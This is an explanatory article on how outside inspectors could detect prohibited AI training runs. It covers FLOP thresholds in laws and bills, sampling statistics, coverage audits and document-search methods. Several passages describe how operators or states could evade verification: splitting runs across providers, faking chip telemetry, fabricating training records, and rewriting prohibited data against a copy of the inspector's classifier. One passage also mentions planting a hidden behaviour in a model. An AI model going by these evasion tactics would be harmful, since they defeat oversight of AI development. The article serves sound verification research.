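# Detecting prohibited AI training runs: external monitoring and verification

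## What a prohibited training run is and what an inspector looks for

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some laws already attach duties to training runs above a certain size, and some draft laws and proposed international agreements would forbid certain runs. A prohibited run is one that breaks a rule, set by law or agreement, on its size, data, method or authorisation. The inspector is whoever checks from outside, whether a government, a treaty body or an auditor. The operator runs the chips and has to submit to the check.

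Detection matters most when anyone who holds back alone would be at a disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust other states to do the same. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that verification should very probably detect a violation, and should do so before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

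That standard is hard to meet because prohibited training uses the same chips, in the same buildings, as the legal work of answering customers' questions.

### Training and inference

In each step of training, the model takes in a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and predicts each token from those before it, which is called the forward pass. The program then compares the predictions with the real text and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to calculate how a small change to each weight would have altered the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then starts on the next batch. Inference, the running of a finished model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass and does not change the weights.

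The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In the forward pass each weight multiplies one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per weight per token. The backward pass does two calculations of that kind, one to carry the error down to the layer below and one to find the correction for the layer's own weights, which makes 4 more. So training costs about 6 FLOP per weight per token and inference about 2. With "parameters" as the usual word for weights, the standard estimate for a whole run is:

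FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, and for models that use only some of their weights on each token, it includes only those weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modern data-centre chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on such work, so 10,000 of them would deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. An inspector who visits every three months could easily miss the entire run.

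A total of this kind does not show that training took place. The finished model could use the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to process 45 trillion tokens for its users, and a large company's inference business could plausibly use that much, so the inspector needs further evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, base their detection on the backward pass, which takes about twice the computation of the forward pass and so consumes more energy. But that difference is per token. A chip has the same maximum number of operations per second in either job, so a high rate of computation does not by itself show that the chip is training. Patterns of memory use and communication over time are more telling. Training has to hold intermediate results in memory until the backward pass has used them, and chips that share a run have to keep exchanging corrections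 so that their copies of the weights agree. Inference requires no such exchange, though a large model spread over several chips still creates heavy traffic among them.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the weights are adjusted to favour what scored well. While the model writes the attempts, the hardware is running inference. A rule that counts only the weight updates would therefore miss much of the computation, but if the attempts count too, inspectors must be able to tell them from ordinary inference for customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses a broad count that includes computing for the original run and for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

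### Rules on size, data, method and authorisation

Wasil and colleagues give examples of all four kinds of rule. An agreement might cap the FLOP in a run, restrict the training data, restrict the training algorithm, or require a licence before the run starts. The kinds overlap in practice, but the inspector has to prove something different for each.

To enforce a limit on the size of a training run, an inspector has to add up the computation used across sites and over time. An operator can stop a run, save the weights and resume months later in another building, without the total at any single site exceeding the limit. The inspector therefore needs the full training history of a set of weights, from the first batch to the last, and a record of one cluster's activity last week covers only part of it.

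A developer can break a data rule with a tiny training run. A few hours on a handful of chips are enough to fine-tune a model on forbidden material, and neither the power bill nor the FLOP total will look unusual. The evidence is in the dataset, the records of what went into it, or the behaviour of the finished model.

Rules on method are rarer and probably the hardest to check, since two runs can use the same chips and data for the same length of time and differ only in their code. One current American proposal would let a government body require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could in effect ban AI systems from building their successors unaided. To enforce that requirement, an inspector would have to find out whether people or AI systems made the decisions during the run.

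Authorisation should be comparatively simple to check, but only if the inspector already knows that the run exists, because the operator either holds a licence for it or does not.

Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work is the same for all such rules. An inspector establishes which model, data and code an operator really used, then tests them against the rule's requirements. They also set aside whether the technical rule serves its purpose, which no inspection can determine. A perfectly enforced FLOP limit may still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute than the limit.

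### Thresholds in law and in draft

The best-known threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission and meet further safety duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish reports on new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework.

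None of these thresholds is a ban. An operator may cross any of them lawfully so long as it does the paperwork, and the violation an inspector would look for is a run that nobody reported. A true ban appears in the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about superintelligence, proposed in 2025. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³. (Rahman, whose detection results come up again below, works at the same institute.)

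The last column of this table gives the time that the 10,000 chips of the earlier example would need to reach each line.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of crossing it | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | 289 days |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published reports, incident reporting | 289 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, further safety duties | 29 days |
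| Scher and colleagues' draft, training | 10²⁴ | Prohibited | 2.9 days |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, fine-tuning | 10²³ | Prohibited | 7 hours |

The 70-billion-parameter run is below every threshold that has been law but more than six times the proposed ban's threshold. The choice of threshold also determines how small a run inspectors must be able to detect. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for 29 days, and a fine-tuning run of 10²³ FLOP needs 100 chips for the same time. Methods designed for the runs Baker and colleagues study may be of little use for these smaller ones, so a claim that "training limits are verifiable" means little unless it specifies the limit.

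Some proposals also set a threshold for data centres. ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces a US bill that covered data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal networking, as well as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre of that size running at 40 per cent of capacity would reach the model threshold in 29 days. A data centre's capacity is easier to check than how it was used, because chips and cooling equipment remain in place after a run ends.

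### The American bills of late 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no US federal law lets the government block a training run on grounds of size or danger, though several bills would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on whether it could also block a training run.

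The July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover training itself. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model above 10²⁶ operations after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

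The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier in development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input to limit. The Secretary of Commerce would gain emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the emergency powers as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

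Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe the requirement as applying to release, so a company could apparently finish training a model before seeking a licence.

Outside this group, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the most sweeping. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). An inspector would find that ban awkward to apply because it depends on a system's level of ability, which is hard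 to measure before the training run is over.

None of these proposals is law yet. LegiScan's tracking page for the July bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July, with no later vote. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

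### Three tasks for the inspector

If one of these rules, or a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, took effect, an inspector would have roughly the two tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguish. The first is to check declared work, meaning the computation that the operator reports, and the second is to search for undeclared work. Undeclared work could take place on known chips whose use the operator has not fully accounted for, or in a data centre that the inspector does not know about.

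Inspectors can search for undeclared facilities using satellite images, heat emissions, electricity use, customs records and informants. After finding a facility, they still have to learn what its chips have been used for.

When inspectors already know about a set of chips, they check whether the chips' activity matches the declaration. They have some kind of access, perhaps to the chips' own readings of their power and memory use (telemetry) or to the cables between the chips. They may only want to know whether the chips are being used for training at all, or they may want to verify that specific code, run on specific data, produced a specific set of weights.

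Searching data and records means examining what a run used and what it left behind, including the training dataset, job logs, invoices and internal messages. Data rules depend almost entirely on this kind of search. It is the most familiar of the tasks because lawyers and accountants have long searched large collections of records. It is also the task most likely to fall to the outside auditors whom frontier developers must hire by 31 December under a White House deadline.

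Weakness in any one of these tasks can undo good work in the others. Inspectors could monitor every declared chip perfectly and still miss a hidden building, or locate every building and still miss a forbidden dataset in one of them. Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. The comparison holds only if the methods have different gaps, and an operator who knows the methods will look for a gap they share.

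### Who might hide a run

How well a method works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer from an operator that owns its hardware, and Baker and colleagues add a state determined to conceal its training runs.

A cloud customer rents chips by the hour and controls little beyond its own program, because the cloud provider runs the operating system, the software that divides each machine among customers, and the machine itself. The customer can disguise training as something else, or split a run across several providers so that each sees only a part that looks innocent. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching a split run depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. The inspector therefore relies on what the provider observes and reports, and the provider has no obvious reason to lie unless it values the customer.

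A company with its own data centre controls all the software, can schedule work as it likes, and could feed the inspector false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore requires chips with built-in protection that stops the operator from switching off the readings or replacing them with invented ones. They regard that as the minimum guarantee, and software alone cannot provide it. The company is still subject to the law, however. Courts can demand its records and fine it, and its employees can report it to the authorities.

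A state can do everything the company can, and it also controls the authorities. Wasil and colleagues list several ways it can evade detection: building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, making its own chips, or stockpiling old ones. It can also threaten informants. It may influence the factories that make the chips, so protections built into the hardware are only as trustworthy as the supplier. The reactions of other states restrain it, and Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a convention from nuclear non-proliferation that treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

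Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader, a customer renting machines and a state. They argue that tricks designed for one carry over reasonably well to the other, because both must spend energy on the backward pass. This seems right for disguises, but it does not hold for tampering, since a state can tamper with almost anything and a customer with almost nothing. Catching evasion on rented machines is therefore weak evidence that a method would work against a hostile government.

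### How to score a search

One example can define the five measures that recur in the evidence on all these methods. Suppose an operator ran 1,000 jobs and 25 of them were prohibited runs. The prevalence of violations is 2.5 per cent. The inspector obtains records for 800 of the jobs, so coverage is 80 per cent. Those 800 include 20 of the prohibited runs and 780 permitted jobs.

The inspector's software is a classifier that has learned from examples to sort jobs into permitted and prohibited. It now flags 55 jobs, of which 16 are prohibited. Its precision, the share of flagged jobs that are violations, is therefore 29 per cent. The other 39 are among the 780 permitted jobs, so the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Recall is the share of all violations that the software finds. It finds 16 of the 25 prohibited jobs, or 64 per cent.

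A laboratory test of the same software would probably show a recall of 80 per cent, because the software detected 16 of the 20 violations in the records it was given. The other five violations were in records that the inspector never got. Published figures nearly always come from laboratory tests. To estimate a method's recall in practice, one has to multiply the published figure by coverage, the share of violations that appear in the records the inspector gets, which is often unknown.

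Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 97.4 per cent precision and 98.9 per cent recall, with a false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent, in a collection where 867 of 1,404 runs were training. The same software would have lower precision where training runs were rarer. An inspector can lower the threshold for flagging a job to miss fewer training runs, but this also produces more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept that trade-off. Their classifier detects training of any kind, including legal training, so the inspector must still find out whether a correctly flagged run broke a rule.

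## Theory: how many checks it takes to find a rare violation

Violations in a training dataset may be far rarer than the training runs that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had to find. Suppose an operator trained a model on a billion documents, and 1,000 of them (one in a million) were prohibited. An inspector could read a random sample, or run a classifier over the whole collection and read the documents it flags. How well either method works depends on whether the inspector wants to catch one violation, find nearly all of them, or prove that few remain.

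### The chance of catching at least one

Call the share of violations p. One random check misses them with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), where kp is the expected number of violations in the sample. Since e^(−3) is about 5 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation requires a sample that would contain three on average. So k must be about 3/p, or 3 million documents in the example. For a given p, the size of the collection hardly matters, so ten billion documents with 10,000 violations would need a sample of the same size.

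A large training run is much easier to catch because it occupies many chips at once. If a run uses 1,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips, p is 1 per cent, and 299 random inspections give a 95 per cent chance of inspecting at least one of them.

The inspector must also be able to tell that an inspected chip took part in the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes chips that save a digital fingerprint of the weights in their memory at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspected chip then reveals the run only if it took part and saved a fingerprint while doing so, so p is the product of those two probabilities. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates how many inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) requires about 24,300, one of 10²⁵ FLOP requires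 771, and one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires 60. Stretching the run over more months on fewer chips gains the operator almost nothing, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Spreading it over several companies helps the operator more, because each company contributes a smaller share of its chips. Shavit therefore proposes sampling the world's chips as a single pool. With ten million chips in the pool, catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run would require 77,200 inspections a year.

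A verifier can sample the steps of a run as well as its chips. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on small networks of up to 500,000 weights. They simulated a cheat who skipped part of the training and invented the missing records, then re-ran ten random segments of each run and compared the results. With a tenth of the run invented, at most 35 per cent of cheats should pass under the formula, and the measured rates were 31 to 49 per cent, depending on the type of network. With three tenths invented, the limit is 3 per cent and the measured rates were 2 to 4 per cent. With half invented, no cheats passed.

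The 49 per cent was 22 runs out of 45. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on an invented segment. In the other, a draw landed on a segment that the cheat had partly computed, and the error was small enough to fall within the tolerance. The formula holds only if a check always detects a violation when it lands on one, which is not always true.

Checking 29 segments would catch 95 per cent of cheats who fabricate a tenth of a run. But a cheat who alters a single segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, would escape the ten-segment check at least 88 per cent of the time.

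If only one document in a collection is prohibited, the inspector must read 95 per cent of the collection to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives figures for an audit that opens a random tenth of a dataset. The audit has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one bad item if there are fifty, but a 10 per cent chance if there is only one.

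### Ten million false alarms

A classifier can examine all billion documents. With 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, which would be an excellent result, it finds 990 of the 1,000 violations. It also flags about 10 million innocent documents, so only about one flagged document in 10,000 is a violation. One person reading a document a minute would need about 80 working years to check them all. AI reviewers would be much faster, but a reviewer that mistook 1 per cent of these innocent documents for violations would still leave 100,000 of them among the real ones.

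This may not matter if one prohibited document is enough to prove that the operator broke the rule. Violations are about 100 times more common among the flagged documents than in the whole collection, so a random sample of 30,000 flagged documents gives the same 95 per cent chance of catching one as a random sample of 3 million from the whole collection. An inspector who wants to find all 990 violations among the flagged documents has to read all 10 million of them.

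Reading every flagged document still does not reveal how many violations the classifier missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with two imaginary collections that have identical flagged documents. The unflagged documents are all innocent in one collection and all prohibited in the other. An inspector who reads only the flagged documents sees no difference between the collections, and so cannot put a useful limit on the number of missed violations.

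### What an empty sample proves

The inspector therefore has to sample the unflagged documents. Lawyers do this when they search a client's files for a lawsuit, and call it elusion testing. The law firm Sidley puts the typical sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Suppose the inspector reads 3,000 unflagged documents and finds nothing prohibited.

When a sample of unflagged documents contains no violations, the detection formula gives an upper bound on the prevalence of violations among them. If the prevalence is p, a sample of n contains no violations with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n. At any higher prevalence, the sample would have included a violation more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that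 have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their own series of operations.

For 3,000 documents the bound is 0.1 per cent. The classifier left 990 million documents unflagged, and 0.1 per cent of those is 990,000. It actually missed ten. The empty sample is consistent with either ten misses or nearly a million, so the recall could be 99 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

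Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn lawyers about the same mistake. If 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, then only 1 per cent of what a search leaves out is relevant, even if the search selects nothing. In the billion-document example, only one in a million of the documents left out by such a search would be a violation. Their protocol includes a sample of 1,600 excluded documents, but they treat finding no relevant ones as giving only a coarse upper limit on what the search missed.

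In a 2023 dispute published on FindLaw, Deal Genius had excluded 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant. At that rate, the excluded pile would contain about 490 relevant documents, with a 95 per cent upper limit of around 1,550. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search had found, which cannot be estimated from this sample.

### Coverage audits

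A coverage audit combines the two counts. The inspector samples unflagged documents to put an upper limit on how many relevant ones the search missed, and samples flagged documents to put a lower limit on how many it found. Together these limits give a minimum for recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive exact limits that hold for samples of any size, and illustrate them with 100,000 sentences, of which a search had flagged 30,000. An inspector reads 300 unflagged sentences and finds none relevant, then reads 500 flagged ones and finds 100 relevant. With 95 per cent confidence, the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences and found at least 4,983, so its recall is at least 85 per cent.

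It depends on relevant sentences being common (about 6 per cent of the collection). The next table applies the same method to the billion documents, assuming that the inspector has read every flagged document and confirmed the 990 violations. The last column gives the chance that the sample contains none of the ten violations the classifier missed.

| Unflagged documents read, none prohibited | Misses still possible | Recall guaranteed | Chance of an empty sample |
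|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 990,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 9,900 | 9% | 99.7% |
| 3 million | 990 | 50% | 97% |
| 26 million | 110 | 90% | 76% |
| 236 million | 10 | 99% | 7% |

The classifier's true recall is 99 per cent, but proving this requires 236 million readings. Even then, the attempt will probably fail because those readings will include at least one of the classifier's ten misses.

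Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, objects to tests that pass a search only if a sample contains no violations. Such a test, if strict enough to reject searches with less than 70 per cent recall, would also reject a search with 90 per cent recall about seven times in ten. The result also depends on the reader's judgement, since calling one borderline document innocent can turn a failure into a pass. Dimm instead proposes sampling from the whole collection until the sample contains 25 violations. The test accepts the search if it had found at least 24 of them, rejects it if it had found 14 or fewer, and otherwise continues sampling. This is fairer to good searches, but if one document in a million is a violation, finding the first 25 requires reading about 25 million documents.

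No cleverer plan can avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of readings must grow in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of unflagged documents and m is the number of missed violations the inspector wants to rule out, even if the inspector uses earlier readings to choose the next document. If m violations are scattered at random among N documents, an inspector who reads T of them has at most an mT/N chance of finding one. When that chance is small, the inspector usually sees exactly what they would see if there were no violations. For 90 per cent recall in the example, the theorem gives a minimum of about 8 million readings on average, compared with 26 million for plain random sampling.

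The guarantee has two further conditions. First, the inspector must settle on the classifier before looking at the sample. An inspector who finds a miss and retrains the classifier to catch it needs a fresh sample for the new version. Second, the readers must recognise violations, or the inspector must know how often they fail to. If they recognise only half, the upper limit on misses doubles. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) accounts for such failures when checking the records of AI tests. To rule out a violation rate of 5 per cent, it gives a sample size of about 75 transcripts for human readers who miss a fifth of violations and about 120 for an automated scanner that misses half, compared with the 59 that perfect readers would need.

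### Looking where violations are likely

Inspectors rarely have to treat all documents alike. They can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the unflagged documents into groups, for instance by source, date or classifier score, and reading more from the suspicious groups. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 10 million documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Reading 3.1 million of those documents at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. Inspectors who sampled at random from all the unflagged documents would have to read about 256 million for the same chance.

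The saving disappears if the guess is wrong, because the inspector is then less likely to find violations in the other groups than without stratification. Stratification also doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to prove that a pile contains no violations. The upper limit on total missed violations is the sum of the limits for each group, and the limit stays high for a large group that the inspector has barely sampled.

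Weighted sampling does the same thing document by document, giving more suspicious documents a higher chance of selection. The inspector can correct for this by counting a violation that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection as 1,000 violations in the estimate. This works only if every document had some chance of selection and the inspector knows what it was. Even then, the estimate can be very unstable, because one violation found among lightly sampled documents may add thousands to it.

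### Planted test items

Another approach is to plant known violations in the collection and count how many the search finds. If it finds all of 300 planted documents, the rule of three gives a recall of at least 99 per cent for documents of that kind. This result does not depend on how common real violations are. The usual method estimates recall directly from real violations, and Dimm calculates that it requires 400 of them to be accurate to about five percentage points. If one document in a million were a violation, the inspector would have to read 400 million documents to find that many, and the collection might not contain enough.

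The saving is very large, but only if the planted documents are as hard to find as the real ones. Strictly, they should be a random sample of all the violations in the collection, including those no search has found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the violations a search has already found are not such a sample. Inspectors have no list of the undiscovered violations, so planting copies of familiar ones measures recall only for that kind.

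An inspector can make the test harder with paraphrases, misspellings or scanning errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also provide limits for these harder tests, but the limits cover only the kinds of variation that the inspector specified in advance. For example, a test with misspellings doesn't guarantee that the search will find a document someone has disguised by translating it.

### Repeated searches

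The share of violations that two searches both miss is the first search's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the violations the first missed. If each search misses 10 per cent of violations and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. But documents that are hard for one search are usually hard for the next. If the second search instead finds only a fifth of what the first missed, the pair still misses 8 per cent. Reading everything that either search flags can also nearly double the false alarms.

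Investigators can estimate the total number of violations from the overlap between two searches, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose each search finds 900 violations, and 810 appear in both lists. The second search therefore found 90 per cent of the violations in the first list. If it also found 90 per cent of all violations, the total is 900 ÷ 0.9, or 1,000. Now suppose both searches rely on the same keywords and find the same 900 violations. The estimate is then 900, which omits the 100 violations that do not contain those keywords.

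### When the operator chooses what to hide

Planted items and measured recall are reliable guides only if the violations in the collection resemble the ones in the test. An operator with a copy of the inspector's classifier, or something close to it, can make sure they don't by testing each prohibited document in advance, keeping those that pass and rewriting the rest. The classifier's recall on that dataset is then zero, but it still catches 99 per cent of ordinary planted violations, so the inspector gets no warning. Running it again finds nothing, and a second classifier trained on similar examples probably misses many of the same documents. Checking documents that score just below the threshold may not help either, since the operator can keep rewriting until the scores are very low.

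Nguyen and colleagues' experiments showed something close to this. Their simulated cheat filled gaps in the training record with statistics copied from genuine training, plus a little noise. Each of the three statistical detectors they tried rated an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. One of these detectors had picked out runs with corrupted labels 98 to 100 per cent of the time on two of the three types of network. Only re-running randomly chosen segments caught the copied statistics. The researchers did not test a cheat who also designs records to survive the re-running.

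Random sampling is more reliable because the inspector supplies the randomness. If the operator hides 1,000 documents among a billion, 3 million random draws have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, wherever they are hidden. But the operator must not be able to predict the draw or change the records afterwards. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the data holder first registers a commitment, a set of digital fingerprints that fixes every item without revealing it. Public random numbers that neither side controls then determine the sample.

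They also calculate how often the data holder escapes detection by drawing in secret several times and showing only the best result. With ten bad items in 1,000 and a sample of 100, the chance is 35 per cent with one draw and 88 per cent with five. Independent servers therefore accept only one commitment under each agreed name. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, an operator who sees the draws as training proceeds could wait until after the last draw and then invent the rest of the run without risk.

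The protocol covers only the items that the operator registered. If the operator registers the billion documents but leaves out the 1,000 prohibited ones, a sample of any size has zero chance of catching the violation.

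## Comparative trials: keyword search, classifiers and exhaustive review

An operator who hands over every document may still escape detection if the inspector searches them badly. In the billion-document example, the inspector's classifier had 99 per cent recall. In real collections, researchers have measured recall ranging from 20 per cent, for lawyers using keywords, to 97 per cent, for a classifier that selected three-quarters of the documents.

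### How the methods work

Before a keyword search, a program goes through the collection once and builds an index of which documents contain each word, and where. It can then find a word by looking up one entry, and an exact phrase by checking that its words appear next to each other. In code, the useful terms are the names of functions, software libraries and data files. The search misses any violation that uses different words, so a programmer can hide a function from it by renaming that function throughout a project, which takes one command.

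Fingerprint matching compares the collection with a list of known prohibited items, so it cannot find an item that nobody has listed. A hash function turns each file into a short string of characters, and identical files always give the same string. Changing one letter changes the whole string, so inspectors looking for near-copies instead fingerprint every overlapping run of, say, five words and count how many runs two documents share. Altering one word in the middle of a 1,000-word document changes only five of its 996 runs, but altering every fifth word changes all of them. False alarms are rare, and investigators have used a related method to find illegal images in a public training dataset.

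Similarity search compares passages by meaning. A language model converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. The inspector supplies an example of prohibited text and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the example, but it tends to miss a short violation inside a long passage about something else, because the embedding represents the passage as a whole. There is always a closest passage, even in a collection with no violations, so the inspector also has to set a threshold for similarity.

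A trained classifier gives each document a score. The simplest classifiers count words and short phrases. Larger ones are language models that use context, so they may be able to tell a laboratory protocol from a news report with the same vocabulary. Both are unreliable on documents unlike their training examples. In legal work, training often continues during the search. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a method in which the classifier selects documents, a reviewer marks each one as relevant or not, and the classifier learns from those decisions before selecting more. The method can start from a single relevant document.

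In exhaustive review, people or language models apply a written rule to every document. No earlier step discards documents, so violations are missed only when readers fail to spot them, though readers can make many mistakes. Some violations go undetected because even a careful reader cannot tell from a page of text whether the operator had a licence to use it or which AI model wrote it. Readers who see one document at a time may also miss instructions that are split among several.

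### What keyword searches miss

The classic test of keyword search, reported in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), used a real lawsuit in which the defence team had almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in an IBM search system. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The paralegals revised each query until the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

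Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had missed and that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. They mixed up the material so that the lawyers judged it without knowing where it came from. For the 40 requests they scored, average precision was 79 per cent and average recall was 20 per cent. True recall was probably lower, because they did not count relevant documents in the rest of the collection.

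The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because about four in five of the documents they received were relevant and they never saw the ones the search had missed.

Most misses occurred because relevant documents used different words from the queries. One request concerned an accident, which its critics called an "accident" but those who may have been at fault called an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Documents about a technique called "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time. The searches also missed documents with misspellings such as "guage".

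Blair and Maron also explain why recall falls as a collection grows. Some single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, which was too many to read, so the searcher would require a second word, then a third. The search then finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of all the words and the document contains them all. If the searcher has a 70 per cent chance of thinking of each word, and a relevant document has a 70 per cent chance of containing it, a five-word query finds 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent, of the relevant documents.

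That part of the problem is less serious today. When a program instead of a lawyer reads the results, the search can accept any document that contains at least one of several thousand terms. Two studies from 2026 show that the vocabulary problem remains.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, looked for security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, an AI coding agent, by selecting lines that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A typical rule forbids the agent to write passwords to a log. A security practitioner then read 50 of the files in full and found 95 rules. The search had found 63 of them, or 66 per cent. With so few files, the 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 82 per cent. The search missed rules that developers had phrased as plain statements, split across headings, or written with words it did not look for.

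Zhang (2026), in *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk*, searched transcripts of company earnings calls for workforce trouble such as labour shortages, layoffs and the loss of executives. A search for listed workforce terms found 1.8 million sentences, and a classifier kept 173,000 of them. After checking 250 of the rejected sentences, Zhang estimated the screen's recall at about 73 per cent. This estimate leaves out relevant sentences that contained none of the listed terms, so the recall of the whole screen could be lower. The estimate is also imprecise, because Zhang's interval for the share of rejected sentences that were relevant would allow a recall anywhere from about 40 to 82 per cent.

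### People against machines

Because keyword searches miss so much, the obvious alternative is to have people read everything. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack tested how well exhaustive human review works, using a 2009 search competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched about 836,000 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents relevant to mock legal requests.

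The comparison covered five requests. H5, a company that searches documents for lawyers, handled one, and Cormack's own university team handled four. Both teams used software to choose which documents people should read. For each request, the university team read an average of 14,396 documents, less than 2 per cent of the collection, in about 30 hours. Grossman and Cormack used the judgements of law students and professional reviewers who had read a sample of the collection to estimate how well an exhaustive manual review would have done.

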